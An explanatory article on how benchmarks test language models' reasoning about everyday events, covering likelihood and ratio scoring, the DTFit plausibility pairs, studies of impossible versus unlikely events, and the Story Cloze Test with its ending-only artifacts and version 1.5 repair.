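# How benchmarks test language models on everyday events: causes, time order, counterfactuals and intentions

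## What event reasoning is and how a model's answers are scored

Event reasoning is the ability to judge how likely an event is and how it connects with other events: what caused it, what came before it, what the people in it wanted, and how things would have gone if one fact had been different. Language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers mostly test their event reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Each question, together with its context and answer options, is called an item. The recorded answer is the gold answer, and the wrong options are distractors. *EVEVAL* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight event-reasoning datasets, including DTFit, the Story Cloze Test, e-CARE, TRACIE, SocialIQA and TimeTravel.

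### An event and five questions about it

An event is something that happens and involves participants. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), a manual for people who label text by hand, add that an event is often a change of state and that one word, the trigger, expresses it most clearly. In "Maya heated the milk in a pan", the trigger is "heated", and the participants are Maya, the milk and the pan. An event's arguments are its participants and details such as its time. Annotators who follow the manual also label states that result from events, such as being married or bankrupt, so the distinction between events and states is loose in practice.

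A short story is enough to pose each kind of question:

> Maya took down the cocoa tin and put a pan of milk on the stove. Her phone rang, and she went into the next room to answer it. When she came back, the milk had boiled over.

| Kind of question | Question | Gold answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Which is more likely? | Maya heated the milk in a pan. | Maya heated the milk in a drawer. |
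| Cause and effect | Why did the milk boil over? | Nobody turned the heat down. | The cocoa tin was open. |
| Time order | Did the milk start to warm before or after Maya's call ended? | Before | After |
| Counterfactual change | Suppose Maya had switched the stove off before she left. What does she find? | A pan of warm milk | Milk all over the stove |
| Intention | Why did Maya put the milk on? | To make cocoa | To cool it down |

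Plausibility concerns a single event, and a reader can judge it without the story. The other questions link one event to another. The time question depends on when the milk began to warm, which the story never mentions and a reader has to infer from knowledge of stoves. Causes come before their effects, but an earlier event is not always a cause of a later one. The phone rang before the milk boiled over, but that order alone does not show that the call made it boil over. The counterfactual question requires the reader to keep track of the most, because they must change whatever depended on the lit stove and leave the phone call as it was. The intention question can involve an event that never happens, since Maya may not get her cocoa.

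A test item can also supply one event and a relation and require the model to pick the other event, or supply two events and require the relation between them. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024) use both formats in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Event Reasoning of Large Language Models*. Their relations include a hierarchical one, in which one event is part of another, as warming the milk is part of making cocoa. They also separate knowledge of how a type of scene usually runs, which they call an event schema, from reasoning about a particular scene.

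### Graded answers and a single gold answer

Almost none of the gold answers in the table follow with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument of this kind defeasible, meaning that it is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Unlike a deductively valid conclusion, a defeasible one may no longer follow once premises are added. Suppose a reader knows only that Maya left milk on a hot stove, and infers that it boiled over. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat such an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, for example that Maya later poured a full pan of milk into her cup. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the inference without showing whether the milk boiled over, for example that the stove lowers its own heat when a pan nears boiling.

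Causal claims come in degrees for the same reason. Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, treat causal strength as a number between 0 and 1 that moves as facts arrive:

strength(cause + defeater → effect) < strength(cause → effect) < strength(cause + supporter → effect)

In one example, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The high cost of rebuilding strengthens this causal link, and generous help from neighbouring countries weakens it. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the uncertainty in causal links to two sources. Sometimes the facts are incomplete. Rain makes roads slippery, for instance, but how slippery depends on the surface and on how hard it rains. Sometimes the connection is unstable, as with smoking and lung cancer, since many heavy smokers never develop the disease.

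A multiple-choice item reduces all of this to right or wrong. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, argue that the "correct" option can only mean the one that people agree is most plausible. They had people rate options one at a time on a five-point scale: "impossible", "technically possible", "plausible", "likely" and "very likely". On this reading, a gold answer is only more plausible than the distractors listed with it, and a better answer may exist that nobody listed. Scoring also ignores how much more plausible the gold answer is, so an item whose options people rate 4.8 and 4.6 counts as much as one whose options they rate 5 and 1. People do not always prefer the gold answer, either.

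Items also depend on an unstated assumption that circumstances are normal. For example, a dropped glass normally breaks, but it might not if it lands on a trampoline. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) observes that anyone can argue for or against an answer that is neither certain nor impossible by pointing to circumstances the item leaves open. If a model answers that the glass stays intact, its answer is consistent with the text but conflicts with what the item's writer took for granted, and inferring such assumptions is a large part of common sense.

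### Turning probabilities into a choice

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along an answer option gives the probability of the whole option as a continuation of the context. The products quickly become tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. For an option made of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

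summed log-likelihood = log p(t₁ given context) + log p(t₂ given context, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ given context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. This is likelihood scoring in its plainest form, and it favours short options. No probability exceeds 1, so every extra token lowers the sum or at best leaves it alone. The usual correction is an average:

length-normalised log-likelihood = summed log-likelihood / n

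Here n is the number of tokens. Some evaluators divide by the number of characters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compares this method with three others. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than a hundred languages, divides by the number of bytes.

Length is only part of the trouble. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a model spreads a fixed amount of probability over every possible string, including all the different ways to phrase one idea. If a person wants to get fully under water, "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are both sensible answers, but "bathtub" is the commoner word and takes most of the probability. An item that lists only "whirlpool bath" then makes the model look as if it had missed the point. Stock phrases have the opposite advantage, since they are fairly probable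 after almost anything. A third formula divides this background probability out:

ratio score = p(option given context) / p(option)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of option and context, so papers often call the method PMI. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p(context given option) / p(context). Since p(context) is the same for every option, the method ranks options by how probable each makes the context. The denominator p(option) is hard to estimate because a model's probability for a sentence without context is unreliable. Holtzman and colleagues measure it after a short neutral string that fits the task, such as "because", and Gu and colleagues use "Answer:".

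A test item might give the context "The milk boiled over because" and two options, "it was late" (the distractor) and "the flame was too high" (the gold answer). In this example, where all the probabilities are invented, a model gives the distractor's three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, whose product is 0.002. It gives the gold answer's five tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.4, whose product is 0.0005. When the context is only the word "because", the distractor has a probability of 0.004, because "it was late" is a common phrase, and the gold answer has a probability of 0.000001.

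| | "it was late" | "the flame was too high" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(option given context) | 0.002 | 0.0005 | |
| Summed log-likelihood | −6.21 | −7.60 | "it was late" |
| Length-normalised | −2.07 | −1.52 | "the flame was too high" |
| p(option) | 0.004 | 0.000001 | |
| Ratio score | 0.5 | 500 | "the flame was too high" |

The distractor scores higher on the sum because it is four times as probable. The ratio favours the gold answer because the boiling milk makes the mention of a flame 500 times as likely and "it was late" half as likely. Length normalisation also favours the gold answer, but only because the distractor is shorter. If the distractor had five tokens and the same total probability, it would average −1.24 per token and win. The model is the same in every row, so whether the item counts as right or wrong depends on the scoring method.

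In a similar real case from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, assigned "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed. Using the ratio reversed the choice. But the ratio can also give misleading scores when an option is very rare, because the denominator is so small that a slight increase in probability from the context can produce a large score.

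### Listing the options, or leaving them out

With each of these formulas, the model processes one option at a time, without the others in its input. The order of the options therefore cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes. Unlike a person taking a multiple-choice test, the model cannot compare the options, so there is no sensible way to score one such as "none of the above".

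In the joint-options format, the prompt contains the context, the question and all the options, usually lettered, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares only the probabilities of the letters. Because each candidate answer is a single letter, length and stock phrasing no longer distort the comparison directly. But the model has to connect each letter to its option, which small models may not do reliably, and the order of the options can affect the choice. Evaluators can check for this order effect by running every item twice, the second time with the options reversed. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores the full text of each.

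Both approaches need access to the model's probabilities. Companies that sell closed models often withhold these probabilities, so evaluators have to score the text the model writes, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does for closed models. In the simplest version of free generation, the prompt still lists the options and a program looks for the chosen letter in the reply. A reply in the wrong format counts as an error even if its content is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this long-standing problem.

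Evaluators can also remove the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) have one model answer the question without options and a second model decide whether the reply means the same as a reference answer. They argue that this changes the task, since producing a right answer is harder than picking it out from a few wrong ones. Their method needs questions specific enough to have one right answer, though the wording can vary, and many questions about everyday events are not that specific. For example, if the reference answer for why the milk boiled over is "the flame was too high", the reply "Maya forgot about it" would not match, even though it is also a good explanation.

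### What a score means

The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's choice matches the gold answer. Qian and colleagues also define a finer measure, the probability the model gives the gold answer divided by the total probability it gives all the listed options. If this measure rises from 51% to 99% on a two-option item, accuracy stays the same because the model chooses the gold answer in both cases.

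Accuracy means little without the chance level, the expected accuracy of random guessing: 50% with two options, 25% with four. To compare tests with different numbers of options, evaluators sometimes rescale:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.5 on a two-option test and 0.67 on a four-option test. Scores below chance usually count as zero.

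A model can also beat chance by exploiting an artifact, which is an unintended regularity in the items that reveals the gold answer. For instance, the people who wrote the distractors may have used "never" more often than the people who wrote the right answers. A partial-input test checks for artifacts by hiding part of the item, typically the context, and seeing whether accuracy stays above chance. Chandak and colleagues run a demanding version by training a classifier on the options alone. Above-chance accuracy shows that an artifact exists, but not that a particular model relies on it when given the whole item. The test does not suit every dataset, because items like the pan and drawer pair have no context to hide.

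Scores also depend on how much preparation a model gets. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, and it can teach a model the dataset's artifacts as well as its subject. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a handful, often five, which help a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions work out what the task is. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It suits free generation, because plain likelihood scoring leaves no room for text between the question and the option.

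Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on these items may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Older public benchmarks are most at risk because their items have had years to spread across the web.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference papers on benchmarks, describes it as how far the score supports claims about the phenomenon being tested. High accuracy on questions such as "why did the milk boil over?" is evidence of causal reasoning only to the extent that a model could not answer them correctly by recognising that milk, stoves and flames appear in the same sentences.

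## DTFit and related sentence pairs: telling likely events from unlikely ones

Plausibility is the easiest of the five judgments to test on its own, because the test doesn't need a story. The evaluator compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two short sentences, which either differ in one participant or use the same words with the participants' roles swapped. The model gets the item right if it assigns the higher probability to the more plausible event.

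Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. The comparison relies mainly on how closely the sentences match, because rare words, length and stock phrasing all affect a sentence's probability regardless of how likely the event is. "The milliner adorned the fedora" will tend to score low even if the scene is ordinary, because few people write about milliners. When both sentences in a pair contain the same rare word, it lowers both scores by a similar amount.

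### Building DTFit

Vassallo, Chersoni and colleagues introduced DTFit (Dynamic Thematic Fit) in *Event Knowledge in Sentence Processing* (2018). Thematic fit is how well a noun suits a role in the event that a verb describes. For earlier datasets, people mostly rated single verb-noun pairs, such as how well "brakes" suits the role of something being checked. But the fit also depends on who is checking, since a mechanic is more likely to check brakes and a journalist to check spelling. Experiments had already found that people read the more likely combinations faster.

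Vassallo and colleagues extracted combinations of a verb and an object, such as "build house", from captions that people had written for Flickr photographs. They kept 329 for which a typical doer came easily to mind, added that doer, and replaced the object to make an atypical version of each event. For example, a mason builds a house or a snowman, and a cook cleans a fish or a window. Groups of 20 native English speakers rated how common each event is, from 1 (very atypical) to 7 (very typical). The researchers also took 50 of the combinations to test instruments and 50 to test locations, adding the instrument or location as a fourth element. A mason mixes cement with a trowel or a spoon, and a student drinks beer in a pub or a classroom.

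The atypical events are still possible, since a mason can build a snowman. DTFit includes the ratings, so researchers can also check how closely a model's scores follow them across the whole set. The first systems tested on DTFit, which scored nouns by the words that occur near them in parsed text, did poorly. Their best accuracy was 73% for objects, 66% for locations and 60% for instruments.

### Sensitivity to particular words

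In *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?*, Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2021) used DTFit to test BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three early models built on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They turned each combination into a sentence, hid the word that varied and compared the probabilities each model gave the two candidates. RoBERTa, which had the most training text, gave the typical doer the higher probability in 89% of pairs and the typical object in 91%. Its rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 for instruments to 0.73 for locations, where 1 would mean that it ranked the combinations in the same order as people did. The instrument figure covers only 31 of 100 combinations, because the others contained words missing from at least one model's vocabulary.

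The Structured Distributional Model, an older kind of system, also scored 89% and 91%, after training on far less text. It looks up typical participants in a network of events that its makers extracted from parsed text.

The transformers' mistakes give some reason for caution. The smaller BERT gave "soup" a higher probability than "cement" as the thing a mason mixed, though people had rated the two events 1.95 and 6.65. People often mix soup, and the mason seems to have counted for little. (The cat in the title is a weaker example. The paper lists it among the errors, but the log probabilities printed there put milk ahead of coffee.)

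Pedinotti and colleagues also tested small sets of altered sentences. In 31 pairs they replaced the atypical object with one that often follows the verb, as in "The terrorist released the album" against "The terrorist released the hostage". The larger BERT got only six of these wrong, so its scores did not simply depend on how familiar the verb and object were together. In 39 other pairs they replaced the typical object with a rarer synonym. Accuracy was much lower on these, at 53% for the larger BERT and 37% for the smaller one, with "book" scoring higher than "captive" as the thing a terrorist released. These pairs no longer control for word frequency, because they compare a rare word with a common one. The result therefore shows that the probability depends on the particular wording, but not that BERT had failed to connect terrorists with captives.

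Word order also affected RoBERTa's predictions. In a plain active sentence about a guard opening a door, its top prediction for the instrument was "key", at 22%. In "It was with the ___ that the guard opened the door", its top prediction was "gun", at 4%.

The models also did worse when both events in a pair were strange but only one was physically possible, such as a student climbing a ship and a student climbing water. The transformers scored between 63% and 77% on these pairs. DTFit cannot test for this weakness because every pair in it includes a typical event.

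### Impossible events and unlikely events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, directly compared the two kinds of implausible event, impossible and unlikely. In their main set, the two participants swap roles. Swapping a person and a thing usually produces an impossible event, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher" (128 pairs). Swapping two animate participants usually produces an unlikely one, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny" (129 pairs). In another 134 pairs both versions are plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback or the reverse, and the models scored them about equally, as people did. The researchers added 395 pairs from DTFit and 38 more in which two people swap roles.

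The main set uses plausibility ratings from 658 of the 966 people recruited online, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each sentence received about 23 ratings on average. The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-J. A later version of the paper added MPT, a 2023 model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None of the models was fine-tuned. In the table, the rating gap is the average difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

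| Less plausible sentence | Rating gap | People | MPT | GPT-J | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: The laptop bought the teacher. | 0.78 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| Unlikely, from DTFit: The actor won the battle. | 0.55 | 99% | 93% | 89% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Unlikely, small set: The criminal is arresting the cop. | 0.76 | 100% | 89% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
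| Unlikely, main set: The boy tutored the nanny. | 0.38 | 95% | 84% | 75% | 74% | 78% | 77% |

The models averaged 96% on the impossible events and 78% on the unlikely ones in the main set. People scored perfectly in the first row partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded raters whose scores for the possible and impossible sentences differed by less than one point. The human figures also come from averaged ratings, which are steadier than any one person's. Neither fact explains why the models' scores fell so much more than people's between the first row and the last.

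Several simpler explanations could account for the drop. Accuracy was lower on DTFit even though its sentences, like the impossible ones, pair a person with a thing, so the difference isn't just that this pairing makes the roles easier to tell apart. Rare words alone don't explain it either, because DTFit's words are more common on average than those in the impossible set. The two sentences in an unlikely pair may simply be closer in plausibility, and the rating gap of 0.38 suggests that many are. People's ratings contradicted the gold answer in four of the 19 main-set pairs that at most two of the five models got right. The best evidence against this explanation comes from the cop-and-criminal pairs, where the models averaged 85% even though people found the pairs about as clear-cut as the impossible ones. That comparison includes only 38 pairs, though, so it is better evidence that a gap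 exists than of how large it is.

Kauf and colleagues favour an explanation based on what verbs require. "Buy", for example, requires a living buyer, a rule linguists call a selectional restriction. A model that has learned this rule can reject any sentence in which a laptop buys something, even if it has learned nothing about teachers. Ranking the nanny above the boy as a tutor requires information about who usually tutors whom. Text is a poor source for this because people tend to write about the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. This reporting bias makes unlikely events more common in text than in life, but hardly anyone writes about laptops buying teachers. Kauf and colleagues suggest the bias as a possible cause but do not test it. Model size helped somewhat, with accuracy on the unlikely pairs rising steadily across seven models that predict the next word.

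### Changing the wording

A model with general knowledge of an event should score it similarly however it is phrased. Kauf and colleagues tested this by comparing scores across versions of the same sentence. Scores for active and passive versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.93 for the models and 0.96 for people. When synonyms replaced the main words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer," the correlation was still 0.90 for people but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the models.

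The models' scores for plausible sentences and their implausible, role-swapped versions rose and fell together, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95, because both versions contain the same words. Plausibility had a reliable but small additional effect. This is enough to rank two matched sentences, but an implausible sentence made of common words can easily outscore a plausible one made of rare words.

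### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

In Kauf and colleagues' pairs, the more plausible sentence always describes an ordinary event. Two studies from 2025 looked more closely at pairs in which neither event is likely.

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) has 70 items, each an everyday action with several possible endings. For example, someone bakes a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable, meaning that nobody can imagine it in any possible world). People sorted the events into these categories consistently, although they rated the likelihood of impossible and inconceivable events as equally close to zero. Probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters separated all four categories.

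*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison harder by including pairs in which the impossible sentence contains the word more closely associated with the context. One example is about who or what discovered the cure for a disease. The typical answer is a doctor. A patient or a guest could also have discovered it, but a medication or a stamp could not. Yet "medication" is more closely associated with cures than "guest" is. The table gives the share of about 150 English pairs in which models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and for the whole range of models.

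| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% | 96–100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 97% | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 79% | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 31% | 17–43% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row, so the last row shows a consistent bias toward the wrong answer. In Mandarin, too, no model did better than chance on this contrast. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency also affected the results, but the effects of association and typicality remained after they accounted for it.

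More training did not help either. The researchers tracked the Pythia models, which have copies saved at many points in training. Between an early copy and the final one, the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 81% at telling a doctor from a patient but fell from 42% to 28% at telling a guest from a medication.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Swapping the roles in a sentence leaves its words unchanged, so association cannot favour either version, and models reject the impossible event almost every time. Models do learn something about who can do what, but a strong association can outweigh it. Hu and colleagues compared whole categories and did not try to make the impossible endings more closely associated with the action than the improbable ones. "Impossible" also covers different kinds of event. A cake baking in a freezer breaks a law of physics, while a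 medication that discovers a cure breaks a selectional restriction, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues call inconceivable.

Michaelov and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 14 billion parameters and no instruction training. The models failed a test of which sentence they assigned a higher probability. A newer chat model might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

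### Asking the model directly

Sentence probabilities and direct questions can give different results. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on DTFit and the role-exchange pairs in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and a smaller version of MPT), before and after training to follow instructions. Probabilities gave steady results of 91–93% on DTFit, 93–97% on the impossible events and 71–82% on the unlikely ones. With direct questions, Falcon and MPT performed at chance level whatever the prompt.

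Mistral's score on the unlikely pairs depended heavily on how it was tested. The instruction-trained version scored 73% by probability, 84% when the prompt listed both sentences and asked which was more plausible, and 61% when it had to rate each sentence from 1 to 7. The base model scored 82% by probability, so instruction training lowered that score.

When these small models from 2023 fail a direct question, the failure may be due more to trouble following the prompt than to poor knowledge of events. Current models follow much harder instructions, so the advantage of probabilities may not carry over to them. The two methods also measure different things, since a sentence's probability reflects how likely someone is to write it, including any reporting bias, while a question about plausibility is about the event itself.

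### Beyond a single sentence

Ranking a pair correctly shows that a model can tell which of two descriptions is more likely without any context. Context can change which one is more likely. "She had a little beak" is odd to write about a girl, unless the sentence before it says that she dressed up as a canary. The 2024 study by Kauf and colleagues included short contexts like this one, and they mostly moved the models' probabilities in the expected direction.

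Even so, the context there bears directly on the sentence being tested. A model could rank the pub above the classroom as a place for a student to drink beer, but still fail to account for an earlier statement, several sentences back in a story, that this student has given up drinking. To choose a sensible ending, it would have to retain that fact and identify which ending conflicts with it.

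## The Story Cloze Test: choosing the right ending to a short story

In the Story Cloze Test, a model gets the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. Both endings are plausible on their own, so in principle a model needs the story to choose between them. But the year after the test came out, two research groups found that a simple classifier could pick the right ending more than 70% of the time from the endings alone.

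### Predicting the next event in a script

The test grew out of work on scripts, the sequences of events that people expect in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, for example, a customer sits down, orders, eats and pays. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers wrote scripts by hand. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) tried to extract something similar from about a million newspaper articles.

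Their program follows one participant, the protagonist, through an article and records each verb together with the protagonist's grammatical role. A passage about a football player called McCann gives five events: McCann threw, someone pulled McCann aside, someone told McCann something, McCann would start, and McCann completed his passes. For any two events a and b, the program calculates

pmi(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

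where p(a, b) reflects how often the two events share a participant. This is the pointwise mutual information behind the ratio score, applied here to a pair of events instead of an option and its context.

A cloze test is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. In the narrative cloze, the evaluator removes one event, and the program ranks every candidate by the sum of its pmi values with the remaining events. If a person pleads, admits something and is convicted, the program's first guess is that the person is sentenced. The score is the removed event's position in the ranking, averaged over 740 tests from 69 news stories. With about 9,000 candidate verbs, the average position was 1,160, against 1,826 for a version that counted any two verbs in the same article as related. Chambers and Jurafsky offered these tests only as a way to compare systems and did not claim that people could solve them.

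In *What Happens Next?*, Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016) turned the task into multiple choice narrative cloze (MCNC). They wanted to include the other participants in each event, because the verb alone can mean very different things, as in performing a play and performing surgery. Ranking every combination of verb and participants would have been unmanageable, so the model chooses from five events. The correct one comes from the article, and the other four are picked at random from elsewhere in the corpus, with the protagonist's name swapped in.

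In one MCNC example, a man called Giardino dies, attends a reunion, holds a position, leads an effort, improves an operation and proposes a cut, among other things. The model then has to choose whether he receives a response, drives a mile, seems, discovers the truth or modernizes a procedure. The correct answer is that he modernizes a procedure. Chambers and Jurafsky's method scored 30.5% on MCNC, where chance is 20%, and a neural network that combined each verb with its participants scored 49.6%.

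The events follow the order of the article, presumably an obituary, so "next" means next in the text, and Giardino is listed as modernizing the procedure some time after his death. Because the distractors are random, a model can also succeed by matching topics. Procedures, operations and cuts all belong to office life, unlike driving a mile.

### Five-sentence stories with two endings

Chambers also helped design the replacement for his own narrative cloze test. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) criticized the older test on several grounds. A system that always guessed the most common events, such as "X said", scored extremely well. Recent studies had extracted their test chains automatically, and nobody had checked them. The chains came mostly from news, which has little to do with daily life.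 Reducing an event to a verb and a role also loses too much information, so that going to a homeless shelter counts as the same event as going to the beach.

The researchers decided to use whole sentences and to have people write the stories. For the collection, called ROCStories, 932 online workers wrote 49,255 five-sentence stories, and it later grew to about 100,000 stories. Workers could choose any subject, but the story had to be realistic, with a clear beginning and end, something happening in between and nothing irrelevant. No sentence could exceed 70 characters. To check that the stories were coherent, the researchers shuffled the sentences of 50 random stories and had five people put each story back in order. The majority's order matched the original for 86% of the stories.

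For the test itself, workers saw the first four sentences of 13,500 stories and wrote a "right ending" and a "wrong ending" for each. Both had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. One of the published items, with the context condensed, looks like this:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | Karen's college gives her a roommate in her first year. The roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen gladly accepts. The concert is thrilling. |
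| Gold answer | Karen became good friends with her roommate. |
| Distractor | Karen hated her roommate. |

The story doesn't strictly rule out the wrong ending, but the researchers tried to avoid borderline cases. They turned each item into two complete stories and had three people rate each story. They kept an item only if all three gave the top rating to the story with the right ending and the middle rating to the story with the wrong one. This left 3,742 of the 13,500 items, which they split evenly into a development set, for tuning systems, and a test set. People score 100% on the test, but the filter had already removed every item on which the raters disagreed.

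Mostafazadeh and colleagues then tried a range of simple methods, such as choosing the ending that shared more words with the story, matched its mood, or had a main event with more search engine hits. Nearly all scored between 47% and 55%. Chambers and Jurafsky's method scored 47.8% when trained on news and 49.4% when trained on ROCStories. The best system, a neural network that placed stories and endings in a shared space and picked the ending closer to the story, scored 58.5%. The researchers concluded that any model that did well on the test must have "some level of deeper story understanding".

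They still needed to check that conclusion by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of ending apart from the endings alone. Their only real attempt to answer without the story was the search engine method, which was not trained on the items.

### Picking the ending without the story

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, did exactly that. They used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. It had three kinds of feature, all taken from the ending alone:

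- the number of words;
- sequences of one to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their part of speech;
- sequences of four characters.

Because the main words were replaced with labels such as "noun", the word sequences mostly recorded how a sentence was built, not what it was about. The character sequences could still contain pieces of particular words.

The researchers could not train their classifier on ROCStories because its stories have no wrong endings. Instead, they trained it on 3,366 endings from the development set and kept 374 back to tune the method. When the classifier labelled each ending in the test set separately, it was right 64.5% of the time. But each item has exactly one right ending, so when both endings got the same label, the researchers reversed the label the classifier was less confident about. This raised accuracy to 72.4%, compared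 with 58.5% for the original baseline and about two points below the best system that used ROCStories.

Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel independently published almost the same result in *Pay Attention to the Ending* (2017). Their system, which used only the endings, scored 72.5%, and they found that right and wrong endings differed in sentiment, negation and length.

Training on the development set was common practice by then. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, an entry in a 2017 competition on the test, also treated the task as supervised classification. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) found that models did better after training on the 1,871 development items than on 98,161 complete stories. The development set has the advantage of containing examples of the choice a model has to make, and it is the only place where a model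 can learn what wrong endings look like.

### Why wrong endings read differently

The same worker wrote both endings for each story, so the result must come from differences between the two writing tasks rather than between writers. Schwartz and colleagues found that wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75) and had fewer pronouns. Wrong endings also more often began with a name, ended with a noun and used negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and used "and" more often.

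Schwartz and colleagues compare this with research on lying. Deceptive writing also tends to have fewer pronouns and more negative language, perhaps because making something up takes extra mental effort. They offer this only as a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that workers write a wrong ending by reversing the obvious right one. If the obvious ending is that Karen and her roommate become friends, the quickest way to write a wrong one is to have Karen hate her roommate. Since many of these stories end happily, the reversed versions end unhappily. A classifier that prefers cheerful endings has learned something about how people like to finish stories, without learning anything about the events in Karen's story.

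The task affected style even when workers were writing right endings. The same features could distinguish the fifth sentence of an original ROCStories story from a right ending that another worker had added later, with 68.5% accuracy. The original endings were longer, at 11 words on average, and had more exclamation marks. This is a problem for training on ROCStories, because its endings differ in style even from the right endings in the test.

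Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small recurrent language model, a type that predates the transformer, on ROCStories. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story yielded an accuracy of only 55%. Using the ratio score instead raised accuracy to 67.7% with the same model and items. Holtzman and colleagues studied this score in larger models four years later.

The language model's 67.7% is lower than the style classifier's 72.4%, but it is better evidence that a system used the story. The language model never trained on wrong endings, so it could not learn how workers write them, and the ratio removes much of the advantage an ending gets from common wording. Adding the language model's probabilities to the style features raised accuracy to 75.2%, the best result on the test at the time, though the style features alone had reached most of that score without using the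 story.

### Version 1.5

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (2018), Sharma, Allen and colleagues, including Mostafazadeh, set out to repair the test. They first built their own classifier that saw only the endings, which scored 71.5% on the original items, and looked for more differences between right and wrong endings. Right endings were more positive on average. The word "pizza" was unusually common in wrong ones, perhaps because workers replaced something in a sensible ending with the first ordinary thing that came to mind.

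Using 5,000 new stories, they tried two ways of collecting endings. In the first, workers again wrote both endings, but had to keep them on the same subject, similar in tone and within two words of each other in length. In the second, the story's own fifth sentence was the right ending, and another worker made the wrong one by editing that sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense on its own and differ in length from the original by at most three words, and workers couldn't simply add "not".

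Neither method helped much at first. The ending-only classifier scored 70.9% on items from the first method and 69.5% on items from the second. The researchers preferred the second method and again had human raters filter the items, which left 1,571 each for development and testing. On this final set, version 1.5, the classifier scored 64.4%. Its margin over chance fell from 21.5 points to 14.4, or by about a third. Differences in how often word sequences appeared in right and wrong endings fell by about half, although version 1.5 is also a sixth smaller, which would reduce differences in raw counts somewhat.

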